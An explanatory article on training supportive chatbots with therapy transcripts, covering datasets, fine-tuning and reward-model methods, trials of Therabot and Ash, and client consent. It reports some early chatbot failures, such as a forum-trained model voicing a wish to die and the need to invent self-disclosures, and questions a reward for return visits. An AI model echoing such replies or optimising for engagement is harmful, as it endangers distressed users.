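# Counselling and therapy transcripts as training data for supportive AI

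## What are therapy transcripts, and how can a model learn from them?

A therapy transcript is a written record of what a client and a therapist said or typed to each other, word for word or nearly so. Psychologists have used transcripts since the 1940s to study what therapists do and to teach beginners. AI developers now want them to train large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. These models learn to write by imitating text, so a developer who wants one to respond well to a person in distress looks for examples of someone doing that, and sessions with trained therapists are an obvious source.

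People already talk to these programs about their troubles. More than three-quarters of the psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who discussed using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), a news summary for clinicians.

Developers want to teach models several kinds of supportive behaviour. The most everyday kind is the comfort a good friend offers after a bad week, which computer scientists study as "emotional support conversation". Counselling goes further, and Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, describe it as a short-term, supportive process that helps people cope with life's difficulties. In psychotherapy, a clinician follows a method over many sessions to relieve a disorder such as depression. Zhang and colleagues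 worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to define seven principles of a good reply. Four of them (empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm) would suit almost any chatbot. The other three are more specific to counselling, and call for helping clients explore their own thoughts, strengthening their confidence in their own decisions, and responding to how ready they are to change. These are harder for a program that people mostly use to get answers. Language models tend to give generic advice, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues note in *DiaCBT* (2025), and developers hope that training on examples of therapists holding back will correct this.

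Two methods of therapy come up often in this work. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) deals with the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. Client and therapist identify the quick "automatic thoughts" that a situation sets off, test them, and trace them back to "core beliefs" about oneself and the world. Motivational interviewing is a style of conversation for people who are unsure whether to change something, such as their drinking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying reasons.

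### What counts as therapy data

The phrase "therapy data" covers several quite different records, and a model can learn to talk like a therapist from only some of them.

An audio or video recording preserves the most about a session, including tone, pauses and tears. Carl Rogers, one of the founders of humanistic psychology, began recording sessions for research and training in the 1940s, and a 2003 catalogue lists 158 transcripts of sessions with 51 clients, as Zhang recounts in *Analysing Carl Rogers’s Psychotherapy* (2026). Cheap tape recorders then made this kind of research more widespread, according to *CACTI*, a paper on software for coding what happens in sessions. But some of the best-known recordings are atypical. The Rogers films that training courses still show were produced and edited to demonstrate a method. The Alexander Street collection, a commercial library of transcripts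 that many AI researchers use, contains both ordinary sessions and demonstrations for trainees.

For decades, people had to type therapy transcripts from recordings. Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, say transcripts stayed rare because therapists seldom recorded sessions outside training and clinical trials, and because typing them up took a great deal of time and money. The 100 sessions in their sample averaged 45 minutes and about 6,600 words. In *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling*, psychology students typed the German transcripts from videotape, and after the third session the project could afford to transcribe only every fifth one.

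When Miner and colleagues ran their recordings through Google's commercial speech recognition, it got about one word in four wrong. It transcribed "depressed" as "the preston" and, in a question about plans to "hurt yourself", produced "dirt yourself". Accuracy has improved a great deal since. Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, transcribed 77 one-hour sessions from 2023 with two automatic systems, and a check of 2,000 words found 97% and 99% of them correct. The researchers then replaced the names of clients' husbands, home towns and employers with placeholders by hand.

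The larger change is that transcripts now accumulate as a by-product of paperwork. AI note-taking software transcribes a session and drafts the therapist's entry for the medical record. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), note-taking was the most common use of AI in practice, at 26%. *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) analyses 22,337 sessions supplied by one company, Eleos Health. The sessions came from 50 American treatment programmes over about three and a half years, and the collection is much larger than the Rogers catalogue. Each file is a table with three main columns for the speaker, the time and what was said.

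Large collections tend to include faulty transcripts. Mor Naim and colleagues had people read parts of 100 of these transcripts, and 36 had problems such as incomprehensible passages, very short recordings or words credited to the wrong speaker. In collections like this, the software sometimes picks up a hallway conversation or a television instead of a session. Crediting words to the wrong speaker is probably the worst fault for training, because a model trained on such a file will sometimes learn to respond as the client.

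Text therapy needs no transcription because the conversation is already written. On services such as Talkspace, client and therapist write to each other through an app, often hours apart, and the company stores the messages. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* draws on Talkspace data from 2016 to 2019, with 455,379 messages from 3,727 clients and 273,208 from 1,359 therapists. Logs like these also resemble chatbot conversations more closely than transcripts of speech do.

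A progress note is a therapist's short entry in the medical record about a session, written for care and billing. It might say that the client avoided a family event, that the client and therapist examined the thoughts behind this, and that they agreed on a task for the week. Unlike a transcript, it doesn't include the conversation itself, so a model trained on progress notes learns to write progress notes. Some therapists also keep private notes on what a client said and their own interpretation of it. US law has a special category for these, "psychotherapy notes", which HHS, the federal health department, defines as a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the medical record.

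Questionnaire scores are the usual way to find out whether clients got better, though they too contain no conversation. The PHQ-9 asks about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of death. The client rates each from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, and higher is worse. Other questionnaires track the working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Miner and colleagues call the alliance the most consistent predictor of how therapy turns out. The Talkspace sample is unusual in having both conversations and scores, since every client filled in at least three symptom questionnaires over six weeks or more.

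### One exchange, five uses

In an invented passage from the middle of a session, a client says that on Saturday she drove to her sister's birthday party, sat in the car outside, and drove home. The therapist asks what went through her mind in the car. "That they'd all ask about work," she says, "and I'd have to say I still haven't got any." The therapist answers, "So the evening had gone badly before you opened the car door." She laughs, agrees, and says she has now managed to fail at a party as well. "You left before anyone could ask," says the therapist. "What do you think your sister would have said, if you'd told her?"

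The exchange has six turns, three from each of them. In CBT terms, her prediction in the car is an automatic thought, and the therapist begins to test it with the last question.

The most direct way to use the passage is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The developer shows the model the first five turns and adjusts it to make the sixth a more likely reply. The therapist's two earlier turns make two more examples, each paired with the dialogue before it. A few sessions can therefore yield many examples. *MAGneT* (2025) describes cutting machine-written sessions with 20 counsellor turns each into 5,400 pairs of dialogue history and reply. Real sessions are longer. The 1,018 CBT recordings in *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* average about 200 therapist turns.

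In symbols, fine-tuning looks for the model settings $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the therapist's reply at turn $t$, $h_t$ is everything in the conversation before that reply (plus any standing instructions), and $p_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to exactly that reply. The logarithm is zero when the model is certain of the therapist's words and falls steeply as they become less likely, so the replies that the model finds most surprising weigh most. In *DiaCBT*, Zhou and colleagues use the same objective in the equivalent form of minimising the negative sum. They also have the model predict a label for the therapist's strategy, such as "Working with Automatic Thoughts".

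Every therapist turn enters that sum in the same way, so the model is trained to reproduce clumsy questions and "mm hmm" as well as good questions. Zhang's study of the Rogers recordings found that sounds like "mm hmm" keep the client talking, but they don't have that effect when a chatbot types them. The formula also doesn't measure whether the client felt better afterwards. Developers can filter the examples before training or use a method that compares replies.

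One such method needs preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same conversation with the better one marked. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, built nearly 7,000 of these from published CBT cases, textbooks and simulated sessions. The counsellor's original reply is the "chosen" one. For the "rejected" one, a language model writes a reply with a subtle fault, based on complaints that clients have made about therapists. For the woman in the car, it might be: "Parties can be tiring. Perhaps you could prepare a few topics of conversation for the next one." This reply is polite but misses that she is ashamed of being out of work. Three licensed CBT practitioners each reviewed 200 of the pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases. This is weaker support for the originals than it may seem, because the rejected replies were written to be worse.

 

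A developer can then use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and a reply and gives out a single number. Zhang, Eack and Chen train theirs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the conversation, $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the therapist's question about the sister scores 1.8 and the tip about conversation topics scores 0.3, the gap of 1.5 means that the reward model puts the chance of the first being the better reply at about 82%. Training widens such gaps. Afterwards the chatbot writes several replies to a new message, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high scorers more likely. The therapist's words have by then dropped out of sight, and what remains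 of them is a standard for judging other replies. (Zhang and colleagues' own pairs contain no therapists' replies. Language models wrote both sides, and another model, GPT-4o, rated them on the seven principles.)

The passage can also serve as reference text that the model looks up when it needs an example. Suppose a user writes that he turned back at the door of a job interview. The software finds the passage about the woman in the car and gives it to the model before it answers. In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model draft a reply, use the draft to search for three good past replies, and then write again. Their stored replies are machine-written, but a real transcript would work the same way. Adding the examples raised GPT-4o's average score from 8.23 to 8.59, with another OpenAI model as the judge. Liu and colleagues also use the lookup while training their own model,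 so that it influences the model itself. If a developer uses the lookup only when the model answers, the model does not change, and deleting the passage from the store is enough to end its use, which it would not be after fine-tuning.

Finally, a developer can use the exchange as a test by hiding the sixth turn, asking a model to write its own, and comparing the two. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) did this with Alexander Street transcripts, sorting each reply into ten "moves" according to what it does in the conversation. The moves include inquiry, shared understanding and challenge. The question about the sister is phrased as an inquiry but would probably count as a challenge, because it tests an assumption. The models in the study asked for more information far more often than the human clinicians did. Baldo and colleagues decline to say that the clinicians were right,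 and the five psychologists who labelled the human sessions agreed only moderately on the labels (0.63 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

All five uses start from the same few lines of talk and raise two central questions. The first is whether a developer may use what the woman in the car told her therapist, which depends on what she agreed to, on privacy law, and on whether anyone could still identify her. The second is whether her therapist's replies are worth imitating. Zhang, Eack and Chen encounter both problems because privacy keeps most real sessions out of researchers' reach, and the quality of the therapists' replies varies widely in the sessions they can get.

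## Which models have been trained on therapy transcripts, and how did they turn out?

Developers have trained several chatbots on records of therapy, but hardly any on verbatim transcripts. The best-known attempt used teaching videos and failed, and its developers then wrote their own dialogues. Researchers trained most of their models on sessions that another language model had condensed and reworded. One company says it trained on real therapeutic interactions but has not said where it got them.

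### Therabot

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, began building a therapy chatbot with his lab in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out. The lab tried three kinds of training data in turn, and he describes how each one turned out in a podcast interview, Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025).

The first kind was posts from online forums where people wrote about their depression and others replied. The team was somewhat hopeful because earlier research had linked such forums to better mental health, including among cancer survivors. But when the researchers typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, the model replied as a depressed person might post on a forum, saying that it had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

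The team then switched to transcripts of psychotherapy videos. The model now answered the same question with "Mm-hm" and told the user to go on. Within three to five turns, it usually said that the user's problems came from their relationship with their mother, though nobody had mentioned her. The lab rated only about 1 in 10 of the replies as both acceptable and tailored to the person.

Jacobson says the material behind this failure came from training videos, which people learning to be therapists watch to see how they should act. A New York Times story, reprinted as The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, likewise calls it "educational psychotherapy footage". The lab therefore tested films chosen for teaching rather than a large sample of ordinary sessions, and it used the much weaker language models of the time. The failure may not show how a model trained on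 transcripts of ordinary sessions would turn out. Jacobson concludes that the models copied whatever was in their training data and that the lab "just had the wrong data".

The team wrote its own data for the third attempt. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours inventing patients with particular problems and writing what an ideal chatbot would say to each, using methods that had worked in randomised trials. A second expert reviewed every dialogue before it was used for training. Psychiatric News describes the dialogues as simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Nine in 10 of the model's replies met the lab's standard about six months before ChatGPT's release.

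Better underlying models, as well as better data, may have contributed to the rise from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. Jacobson told Hepburn in the podcast *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that the lab keeps adopting new models as they appear. The versions in the later trial ran on Falcon and Llama 2, both open models. Still, the forum bot and the video bot failed in such different ways that the data must matter a good deal.

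Writing the dialogues also let Jacobson's team depart from what therapists do. A psychologist may interview a new client for three to six hours before starting treatment, and a model that copied even excellent sessions would have learned to do the same. The team found that users would not accept a chatbot that kept asking questions without offering anything in return, so Therabot starts on whatever problem the user brings.

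In March 2025 the lab published a randomised trial of the finished chatbot, Therabot, in *NEJM AI*. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, describes the design. The researchers recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 immediate access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to chat for four weeks, and they could continue using it for another four.

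After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Clinicians usually count a drop of 5 as meaningful. For anxiety, the groups differed at four weeks by 0.84 standard deviations, which is large, though the plausible range was 0.38 to 1.30. The gap was similar for worry about weight, but had narrowed somewhat by the eighth week. Only seven people dropped out.

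Most news reports repeated the 51% average reduction in symptoms among users with depression, a figure from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after using Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much, so only about 3.7 points of the users' 7.9-point improvement can be credited to Therabot.

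Another reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in. The psychiatrist John Torous told the New York Times that the design could not rule out similar benefits from ChatGPT, or even from a game of Tetris. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment. Staff also supervised Therabot, reading its messages soon after it sent them and stepping in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply.

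These results don't show how well training on transcripts works, because the trial tested the version that learned from written dialogues, not the one that learned from videos. The only result for the video version is the lab's own rating of 1 in 10.

### Research models and reworded sessions

University researchers have had more success with recorded sessions, but they have usually rewritten them first. For *ChatCounselor*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) collected recordings of 260 English-language counselling sessions, each about an hour long, from accredited and experienced counsellors. They found the raw transcripts too fragmented to train on, because some turns contained only a murmur and a single exchange often held too little for a model to learn from. So they had GPT-4 split each transcript into stretches of ten rounds and condense each stretch into one client message and one counsellor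 reply, with instructions to make each longer than 50 words. The resulting dataset, Psych8k, has 8,187 of these pairs, or about 31 per recording.

An example in the paper shows how much this changes. A woman called Sara is depressed after losing a baby. The therapist asks in turn about her husband, past treatment, earlier depression and her family, waiting for an answer each time, before saying that interpersonal therapy (a short treatment centred on relationships) would suit her and asking whether she is open to anything else. In the Psych8k version, Sara gives her history in a single speech, and the counsellor answers with a paragraph of treatment options that ends in a question. A model trained on this pair learns to recommend treatment without seeing the exchange that led to the therapist's recommendation.

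Liu and colleagues trained ChatCounselor, a model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. They tested it by giving 229 questions to several models and having GPT-4 compare pairs of answers on their use of each of seven counselling strategies. ChatCounselor beat the other open models of its size, although Vicuna, the model it started from, came close on giving direct guidance. It lost to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers attribute this loss to GPT-4's bias towards long answers full of suggestions. They may be right, but GPT-4 had also written the training pairs, so its judgements could have favoured ChatCounselor over the other open models. One of the seven strategies was self-disclosure, in which the counsellor shares personal experiences. A chatbot has none, so it can only score well on this strategy by inventing some.

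Later researchers have used Psych8k as a stand-in for real counselling data. *Roleplaying with Structure (2025)*, for example, trains a Llama model on it as the baseline "derived from real-world data", though the paper acknowledges that GPT-4 rewrote the interactions.

The Alexander Street collection, the commercial library of transcripts, has a similar problem with its label. *COMPASS (2024)* describes more than 950 sessions recorded between 1970 and 2012, ranging from psychoanalysis to group counselling, with clients aged from 11 to over 80. Most studies use these sessions for analysis, not to train chatbots. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments (2026)*, for instance, uses 243,407 turns of talk to study how therapists' behaviour relates to clients' responses.

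Kang, Novak and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Specific Improvement on Psychotherapy Chatbot Using Assistant*, trained chatbots on transcripts from the video channel of the publisher Alexander Street. Most of the 1,179 transcripts they kept were presentations and talks about counselling. They then asked GPT-4 to make the text more professional and to improve it from its own knowledge. In one case, GPT-4 added a paragraph to a list of the symptoms of depression, recommending exercise, a healthy diet and a supportive social network.

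Two psychologists rated the resulting answers from 1 to 6 without knowing which model had written them. The average rating for professional quality rose from 3.0 to 3.2 for Llama 2 and from 2.9 to 3.3 for ChatGLM2, a Chinese model. Models that looked up relevant passages before answering did better, at 4.1 and 4.2. These are small gains on 60 answers, and the published examples ask the model to explain a condition such as autism. Such questions test knowledge of the field, and a model could answer them well but still be bad at listening.

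In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) allow a more direct comparison, because they trained the same models on reworded sessions and on machine-written ones. They started with 378 transcripts from a clinical trial that offered problem-solving therapy to family members and others caring for hospice patients. Privacy rules kept them from uploading the transcripts to a commercial service, so they used a small open model, Mistral 7B, on their own machines to summarise each page as one question from the caregiver and one answer from the coach. This produced 6,338 pairs, in which the coach's answers average over 200 words. They used GPT-3.5 to generate another 9,775 pairs, not based on real clients, on 33 topics such as anxiety and family conflict.

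The researchers trained three versions of each of seven open models: one on the interview pairs, one on the synthetic pairs and one on both. All of them answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro scored the answers out of 10 on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety. Four people, a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, also ranked a sample from 1 (best) to 7. The table gives the average score for three of the starting models, with the human ranking in brackets.

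| Starting model | No further training | Interview pairs | Synthetic pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4.02 (4.45) | 7.66 (3.79) | 7.87 (3.65) | 7.83 (3.55) |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 7.20 (3.75) | 7.80 (3.85) | 7.85 (4.00) | 7.78 (3.37) |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 7.99 (3.20) | 7.76 (2.55) | 8.04 (2.35) | 7.89 (3.10) |

LLaMA 2 improved a lot, but it started as a base model that hadn't been trained to answer questions, so almost any set of questions and answers would have helped. Mistral Instruct could already hold a conversation, and the interview pairs lowered its average score, though the human raters liked the result better. Across all seven starting models, the human raters ranked the synthetic version first five times, the mixed version twice, and the interview version never.

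The two judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the versions trained on synthetic data on nearly every measure, while Gemini mostly preferred those trained on interviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo favours text in the style of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The test also put the interview-trained versions at a disadvantage, since people caring for the dying have different troubles from people posting on Reddit, and a single reply to a forum post leaves no room for what a coach does over an hour.

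ChatCounselor did badly in the same test, where it appeared under its other name, ChatPsychiatrist. Human raters gave it an average rank of 5.74, behind two chatbots designed as companions and ahead of only one of the 30 other models.

### Ash

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, says it has trained a chatbot, Ash, on far more material than any of these. It launched Ash as a free app in July 2025, after 18 months of development and tests with 50,000 users. The launch statement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, describes three phases of training. A model first learns from "one of the largest and most diverse datasets of behavioral health data ever assembled", which is supposed to teach it dozens of styles of therapy. Slingshot's clinicians then fine-tune it on decisions such as when to challenge someone, stay silent or end a conversation. Finally, reinforcement learning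 makes the highest-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Nebius, which rents computing power to Slingshot, gives the fullest account of that score in *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*. Most of the weight goes to a reward model that Slingshot trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. A second part combines users' ratings, whether they return to the app, and cues in their language, over hundreds of thousands of interactions. A strong general model also compares replies. The largest model that Slingshot trains this way is Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Ash builds on general training that was not specific to therapy.

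Return visits are an ambiguous signal, because people may come back to an app because it helps them or just because they enjoy its company. Slingshot AI seems aware of this. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, the company says it designs Ash to discourage extensive use, and shows Ash suggesting rest to a user who wants to keep chatting late at night. But neither the slides nor Nebius's account explains how the company reconciles that aim with a reward for returning.

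Derrick Hull, who leads clinical research at Slingshot, speaks of "training on real therapeutic interactions" in the launch statement. Neither that statement nor the account from Nebius gives the source or number of these interactions. They also don't say whether the interactions were spoken sessions or typed messages, what the clients had agreed to, or how much of the "behavioral health data" is conversation. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell what real sessions contributed to Ash.

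The slides give some idea of how Ash behaves. In one example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is about to travel asks for advice on handwashing. A general chatbot responds with a packing list of sanitiser and wipes, which could reinforce the compulsion. Ash asks about the trip and how the user has handled travel before. Developers hope models will learn this restraint from therapy transcripts, but Slingshot picked the examples, and its clinicians' tuning could have produced the same reply without any transcripts.

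Slingshot has also run a ten-week study of Ash's users with New York University. According to the slides, 72% became less lonely and 75% felt more socially connected. Nebius adds that 76% reported fewer symptoms of depression and 77% reported less anxiety, and says that these results rival traditional therapy. Neither source describes a comparison group. Without one, a study can show that most of the people it followed felt better after ten weeks than at the start, but not that Ash was the reason. People tend to download such an app at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did. The percentages also don't show how much people improved, since a one-point drop in symptoms can count the same as a full recovery. Even a study with a control group would test the whole app, including its clinicians' tuning and its rewards,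 rather than the training data alone.

### What do real sessions add to a strong general model?

A good experiment on this question would compare three copies of a current general model. Researchers would train one on word-for-word transcripts of therapy sessions and another on the same amount of machine-written counselling, and give the third only careful instructions. Clients would then talk to all three without knowing which was which. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and the closest ones each leave out an essential part.

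*PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared counselling models over whole simulated sessions, with GPT-4o playing the client. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on Psych8k outscored both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far larger and had detailed instructions to act as skilled CBT counsellors. On guided discovery, the skill of leading clients to their own conclusions through questions, it scored 4.6, compared with 3.9 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini. Its questions also varied more. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's questions were meant to identify the problem, compared with 55% of the Psych8k model's. The Psych8k model more often asked clients to test a thought against reality.

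That is the best result so far for a model trained on data derived from real sessions. But the comparison didn't include Llama 3.1 without the extra training, so there is no way to tell how much of the lead comes from Psych8k. The model also learned from GPT-4's rewritten versions of the sessions, not the original transcripts. Lee and colleagues' own model, trained on machine-written dialogues with an explicit plan for each session, scored even higher on every measure after they refined it with preference pairs. It had an advantage, since the simulated clients came from the same collection of profiles that the researchers used to write its training data.

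Psych8k's makers removed counsellors' small responses. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) counted how often counsellors in seven datasets say something like "uh-huh" or "that sounds difficult" and let the client go on. These responses made up about one in five counsellor turns in transcripts of public counselling videos, and 4 to 5% in typed conversations between people. CACTUS, a large machine-written dataset, had three in 491,304 counsellor turns.

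Qi then picked moments at which a human counsellor had given one of these brief responses and asked various models to continue. GPT-5.4 with ordinary instructions never gave a brief response in Chinese or Japanese. A Japanese model that had learned from role-plays between trained counsellors gave one 83% of the time. A Chinese model trained on real online counselling, with the clients' messages reworded for privacy, did so 13% of the time. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic dialogues almost never did.

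Training on human conversation seems to teach a kind of restraint that strong general models don't show by default, though instructions may also produce it. When Qi told GPT-5.4 to prefer a brief response while the client was still expressing feelings, it gave one 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. But every moment in the test called for a short reply, so a model that answered "I see" every time would have got full marks. The test therefore can't measure whether a model knows when to be brief, which is the harder skill.

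Qi's study also casts doubt on most of the scores above. Two language models rated the quality of the replies on a scale with a maximum of 2.25. In Chinese, GPT-5.4's long replies averaged 2.23, while the human counsellors' brief replies averaged 0.46. If automatic judges give good listening low scores, a model that learned it from real sessions will score lower than one that writes helpful paragraphs. Comparisons like those for ChatCounselor and MentalChat16K may therefore understate what models can learn from transcripts, or at least measure something else.

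Some of the gap between general models and clinicians may also close without training on transcripts. Baldo and colleagues tried two ways of making their models, which asked too many questions, behave more like the clinicians. Describing their ten therapeutic moves in the model's instructions had little effect. Making the model choose a move before each reply roughly halved the average difference from the clinicians' mix of moves, and the model's choice matched the clinician's 7 to 9 percentage points more often. The researchers used the Alexander Street transcripts only for comparison.

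## Have clients and therapists agreed to this use?

Clients have usually agreed to something, but seldom to having their words used to train an AI system. In the arrangements companies have made public, the client typically accepted a privacy policy while signing up for therapy, or the therapist left a default setting on. Neither is informed consent as doctors and researchers understand it.

Secondary use means using a record for a purpose other than its original one. A client gives informed consent to it only if she knows the new purpose, chooses freely, can refuse without losing care, and can withdraw later.

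### Why is consent hard to get?

Therapists have long recorded sessions for purposes other than treatment, and the way they usually ask permission comes close to this standard. Jessica Jackson, who chairs the American Psychological Association's Mental Health Technology Committee, recorded sessions as a graduate student so that a supervisor could listen and give feedback. The clients had consented to very specific conditions, and only other therapists in training could hear the audio, Jackson says in WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated*. The association's ethics code has long required psychologists to get permission before they record anyone. But that rule covers making the recording, and a client who agrees to be recorded for a supervisor has not agreed to other uses a company might make of the recording ten years later.

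Often nobody can tell clients how their transcripts will later be used. Someone who wrote to a Talkspace therapist in 2016 could not have known that the company would build a chatbot, because the company didn't know either. Its plans were still open in 2025, when an analyst asked whether it might license its planned language models to others. Chief executive Jon Cohen answered "any and all of the above, depending on what happens", according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025). Developers could ask for broad consent to future uses, as biobanks do with blood samples. Clients would then be trusting an institution to choose those uses well, which is reasonable only if someone independent oversees the choices.

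Therapists may not know much more than their clients. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and provider, therapists must get consent before they use Abridge, an AI tool that records the whole session. In CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several of these therapists say Kaiser has not told them how long it keeps the recordings, where it keeps them or who has access, so they can't tell their clients. In The Markup's version of the story, Kaiser denies training AI models on the data.

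Free choice is also difficult because clients can find it hard to object during a session. According to an NPR story, Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, had been seeing her therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned an AI note-taking tool. Quinn voiced doubts and asked for time to research it. Halfway through that session, she noticed that the therapist had stopped taking notes and that an iPad was recording. She froze for a bit, then kept talking without objecting. A client who is in crisis, or who is afraid of disappointing the only person she confides in, is even less likely to object.

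Therapists also have a reason to want clients to agree, since a note-taker can save them time. Kym Tolson, a therapist who uses a note-taker called Berries and consults for the company, told NPR that each note now takes her about two minutes instead of 15 to 20. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, says a consent form alone doesn't show an informed choice, because people scroll through forms without reading them or feel pressured to agree. Owens thinks therapists should discuss any recording aloud.

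Transcripts also describe people other than the client and therapist. A client could agree to share what she said about her sister, but the sister, who may come up in every session for a year, is not asked. Asking everyone a client mentions would be impossible, and would reveal that the client is in therapy. Developers can only remove or change details about these people, and they need to do so even when the client has consented.

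Withdrawal may be the hardest of the four conditions to meet. A company can delete a stored transcript, but fine-tuning spreads the influence of each example over millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can isolate one client's influence. The reliable way to remove it is to train the model again without that client's sessions. This may be practical, because fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from nothing, and companies often replace their models anyway. A developer could promise to leave everyone who has withdrawn out of the next version, but it would have to know which transcripts were theirs.

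### Keeping, improving and training

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three things a company can do with a transcript. It can keep the transcript after the therapist has finished with it. It can use the transcript to improve a product, for example by having staff compare it with the note the software drafted and then rewrite the software's instructions. Or it can train a model on the transcript, which changes the model itself. A company may keep transcripts and use them to improve a product without training a model on them.

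SimplePractice sells practice-management software that it says 250,000 therapists use. Its Note Taker tool turns a session into a transcript and a draft progress note. The company used to delete every transcript once the therapist had signed the note, or after seven days. According to its *Transcript retention FAQs*, it now keeps a de-identified copy by default for therapists who start using Note Taker on or after 16 June 2026 (the company also gives the date as 17 June).

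Therapists can switch retention off for all their clients, for one client or for a single session, and Note Taker works the same with it off. But these settings are in the therapist's account, so a client who objects has to know about retention and ask the therapist to switch it off. SimplePractice offers a guide for clients and a sample consent form, but leaves it to therapists to find out from a lawyer or licensing board whether they need the form.

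SimplePractice keeps therapists who already used Note Taker opted out unless they choose otherwise, because it says it did not want to change automatically what they had signed up for. The same reasoning seems to apply to clients. A therapist who turns on Note Taker in July may have clients she has been seeing for years, and the company will keep their transcripts too unless she opts out.

The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, objects that clients may not understand how their words contribute to commercial technology. It also warns that companies are likely to treat confidential disclosures as a source of profit. ClearHealthCosts (2026), which reported the dispute, says some clinicians also fear that the transcripts will help to build AI therapists. A SimplePractice spokesperson replied that "No AI system learns directly from session content" and that the company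 does not use transcripts to build a product that delivers therapy. SimplePractice also says it will never sell the transcripts. It says that neither Anthropic, which supplies the underlying model, nor Amazon, which supplies the computing, may train on the data.

The reply accurately describes rewriting instructions, and it answers the most alarming version of the complaint. Staff do put what they learn from the sessions into the instructions, but a page of general instructions is very unlikely to reproduce what a client said, whereas a fine-tuned model might. The reply does not answer the objection about consent, because clients may reasonably want a say in whether a software company keeps and reads their sessions, even if no model ever trains on them.

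Keeping the transcripts also makes later training possible. SimplePractice says it does no training now and promises to use the transcripts in future only to improve its AI features. Fine-tuning Note Taker would arguably fit that description. By then a client could not withdraw her transcript, because SimplePractice removes the link between each transcript and its client, clinician and practice. The company says this protects privacy, which is plausible, but it also says this prevents it from fulfilling deletion requests. A client who wants to withdraw must do so through her therapist within about a week of the session.

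Berries, by contrast, told NPR that it does not train its models on therapy content. Upheal's *What happens to your clients words?* promises no training until both the client and the therapist have actively agreed. Upheal is advertising against competitors, but the arrangement does let the client and therapist decide separately. But Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* reports that some note-taking companies have quietly written terms that let them sell therapy records for training other AI applications.

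### Talkspace and Tee

Talkspace trained the model for its chatbot, Tee, on the company's very large database and built it on top of other language models, Cohen said before the launch in a podcast from TD Cowen (2026), an investment bank. By 2025 Talkspace's clients and therapists had exchanged 140 million messages containing 8 billion words, he told investors, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. The company launched Tee for adults in June 2026 at $19.99 a month and describes it as a guide, not a therapist.

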